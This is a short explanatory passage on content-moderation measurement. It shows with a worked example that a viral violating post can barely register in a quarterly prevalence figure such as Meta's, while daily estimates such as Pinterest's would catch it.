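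Prevalence can show how widely people see violating content, but it shows rapid spread only if the platform measures it often enough. If a violating post gets a million views in one day on a platform with a billion daily views, it adds 0.1 percentage points to that day's prevalence but only about 0.001 points to the average for a 90-day quarter. Pinterest's daily estimates could detect that increase. Meta publishes quarterly figures rounded to the nearest 0.01%, so the post would normally not change the published figure.
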